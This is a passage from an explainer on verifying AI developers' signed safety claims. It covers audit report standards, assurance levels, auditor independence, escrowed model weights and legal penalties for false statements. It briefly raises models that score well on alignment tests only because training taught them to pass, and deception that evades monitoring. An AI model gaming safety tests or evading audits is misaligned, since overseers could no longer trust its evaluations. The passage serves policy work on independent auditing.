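| Get the newest revocation list for every certificate, including those of timestamp services and chip makers | The theft happened before the signature's trusted timestamp | Marks origin failed, suspends reliance and asks for a new signature |
| Search the whole log for later statements about the claim | The developer has withdrawn it | Marks currency failed and reopens decisions that relied on the claim |
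| Get a consistency proof from the old log snapshot to the current log | The proof fails | Treats the log's receipts as unverified and alerts its witnesses |
| Ask a known contact at the developer whether it signed this digest | The developer denies it | Treats the claim as a suspected forgery |
| Compare the public service with the supplied weights | The answers don't fit | Stops applying the result to the product until the developer explains |
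| Look for newly reported flaws in the tools | A flaw could have changed a result | Repeats every verdict that depended on that tool |

The office needs a record of everyone who received the verdict so that it can send them any correction. If it only files the correction in the archive, other people will keep relying on the old report. The new report should name the one it replaces. If staff haven't finished the late checks by the expiry date, the verdict lapses.

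In the invented case, the October 12 snapshot contains the developer's September 18 withdrawal of the claim and the replacement claim of 93%. The result of the currency check changes from "not verifiable here" to "failed". The regulator had already declined to rely on the original claim, so nobody has to undo a decision. A laboratory that checked only signatures and digests would have accepted that claim 17 days after the developer withdrew it.

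### What published audit reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) proposes a standard audit report. In each report, auditors would identify themselves, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They would also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

A review of 20 evaluation reports found that they were weakest on the facts a later verifier would need most. Only seven specified the auditors' access, computing power or time, and only three included anything about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. None of these disclosures earned full marks. No report stated what would make its findings obsolete.

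The scores measure disclosure, so a report could get full marks on outside review by stating that it had none and explaining why. An honest "not verifiable here" should be treated the same way.

Official guidance hasn't filled these gaps. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies in the study, eight covered disclosure about the integrity of the audit and only two covered access and resources. The researchers recorded only whether each document covered a topic, so these counts show little about how strict the guidance was.

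A regulator should ask for both the Audit Card and the graded verdict, because each covers something the other misses. The card would show that the developer paid the auditor, and the verdict table would show that a revocation list was three weeks out of date. Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work on evaluations and heard that policymakers, short of time and technical background, tend to read the reports at a high level. The five marks should therefore go on the first page. Fuller reporting also takes time, and small evaluators have little to spare.

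### Assurance levels

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the evaluator in the Gemini test. He and his colleagues propose a scale for how confident an auditor can be. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to a company audit as a whole. The last column below is inferred from what each level requires and isn't part of the proposal.

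| Level | Access and duration | What it still can't detect | Offline evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system and a few internal documents, typically over a few weeks | Any intentional concealment | The signed claim and evaluation record, and dated transcripts of the auditor's own queries |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to model internals, samples of logs and staff interviews, over months | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | A numbered record of all runs, weights or an enclave for reruns, and a comparison with the deployed model |
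| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and continuous monitoring, over several years | Compromised monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties | Signed logs of training and computer use, with frequent snapshots and short-lived verdicts |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, unannounced inspections and dismantled hardware | Completely new methods of evasion | Hardware attestations from registered chips, tools the verifiers built, and separate teams that share no equipment |

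The assurance level describes confidence in the conclusion, whatever the conclusion is. An auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a developer that advertises "AAL-2" has told customers nothing about the result.

The invented case doesn't fit the scale neatly. The regulator holds the complete weights, which is more than AAL-1 requires, but it has examined only one claim about one model and interviewed nobody, so it can conclude almost nothing about the company. Even a perfect evidence package couldn't reach AAL-2 alone, because that level also requires interviews and monitoring, which the regulator can't carry out using files on a drive.

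AAL-4, the top of the scale, draws on arms control and assumes that a well-resourced company will cheat wherever it can. That assumption is the best reason to use a sealed machine and independently built tools. But AAL-4 also calls for continuous monitoring, which a sealed machine can't do, so monitoring systems on the developer's site would have to record events as they happened for the laboratory to check later.

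In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026. They thought large investments might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. At the AAL-1 price, auditing a dozen filings would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million. A regulator with less money could check every signature and reserve full audits for its most important decisions.

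AVERI has an interest in the outcome. It endorsed the Illinois bill that made audits compulsory, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

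The White House accord commits its signatories to outside assessment of their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through reviews of very different quality. In her example, a firm helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow review of them and then issues a favourable report.

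She discloses in her article that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter qualifications would probably bring the firm business. Her objection still holds, because the terms she lists are missing from the accord. Her proposed remedy, accreditation, needs more scrutiny because it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient accredited firm.

Brundage and colleagues agree that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They argue that it isn't enough to ban payment that depends on the result, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company, and audit firms to avoid depending on any one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client. AI auditors might struggle to stay below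 that level because so few companies build frontier models. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

If the regulator assigned auditors and paid them from a public fund financed by a levy on developers, developers would not choose their auditors or pay them directly. This would also give the regulator more power over auditors, who might then hesitate to criticise its decisions.

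Placing auditors inside the company creates another kind of dependence. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators at Anthropic and giving them access similar to that of its own risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. He also objected to letting Anthropic redact proprietary or security-sensitive material, although Amodei had ruled out redacting a finding just because it was unfavourable.

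The arrangement Anthropic announced in October partly addresses this problem. According to Neely (2026), *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, METR can publish its risk assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require redactions only in predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic still decides what belongs in each category. A verifier who receives such a report should list the redactions as withheld material and find out whether METR objected to any.

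### Are signed claims worth having?

Even an independent auditor can't verify a claim that is too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra (2026), who works with METR but writes in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are this vague. She adds that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on those tests. She thinks the urgent need is to produce far more evidence, and that people are discussing verification and auditing before there is enough evidence to verify.

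If she is right, a signature could do harm. A regulator might see a valid signature, an auditor's name and four green marks beside the sentence "loss-of-control risk is low", and feel more confident than the science justifies.

Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, starts from a similar complaint, that outsiders can't confirm which system a company tested or whether the transcripts are complete. Audrey Tang, who was involved in setting up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, proposes three steps:

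1. The developer publishes a digest with every version of a model that it deploys.
2. It runs the safety test inside a secure enclave, which records complete transcripts and produces a hardware attestation.
3. It places an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to when the public will get it, for example once public models are more capable on every risk that developers track.

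After the release, anyone could recompute the digest and replay the test. A customer who had saved some prompts and answers could also check whether the service had used that model, provided the service ran with reproducible settings. A developer that had lied in 2026 might therefore face proof of it in 2028. The best argument for signatures is that they prevent a developer from denying what it claimed or quietly replacing the evidence.

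Proof that arrives in 2028 won't help someone who relied on the claim in 2026, and the threat of exposure deters a company only if it expects exposure to hurt it. The developer also shouldn't hold the escrowed copy, since it could fail to release it on time or claim to have lost the file.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A signature makes the developer responsible for something definite when the claim could turn out to be wrong, as "refuses at least 98% of these requests" could. Signing "our safeguards are appropriate" doesn't do this, because nobody can contradict it. A regulator should ask developers to state what result would refute each claim. If they can't, the claim's truth should be marked "not verifiable here" because the claim is too vague.

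Cotra's preferred remedy is for evaluators to publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. Those scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but signed and dated records would make a lie easier to expose.

### What the law does about a false statement

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to recover it. New York's RAISE Act sets maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for the companies concerned. A $1 million penalty would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the laws' $500 million revenue threshold.

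European fines can be much larger. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models if they intentionally or negligently give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. In the United States, knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, usually punishable by up to five years in prison.

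A signature doesn't prove what a developer knew when it made a statement, and in California that knowledge can decide a case because the state has a good-faith exemption. The developer in the invented case could plausibly rely on the exemption for its August 21 claim, because it didn't discover the grading fault until September 18. If it repeated the claim on September 25, it would find the claim much harder to defend. The dated withdrawal notice would help the developer defend the first statement but would be evidence against it on the second. The developer might also argue that a refusal rate isn't a statement about catastrophic risk at all.

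Consumer-protection law may cover claims that the AI statutes don't. Neely, a former lawyer, writes that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. No court has yet ruled on those allegations.
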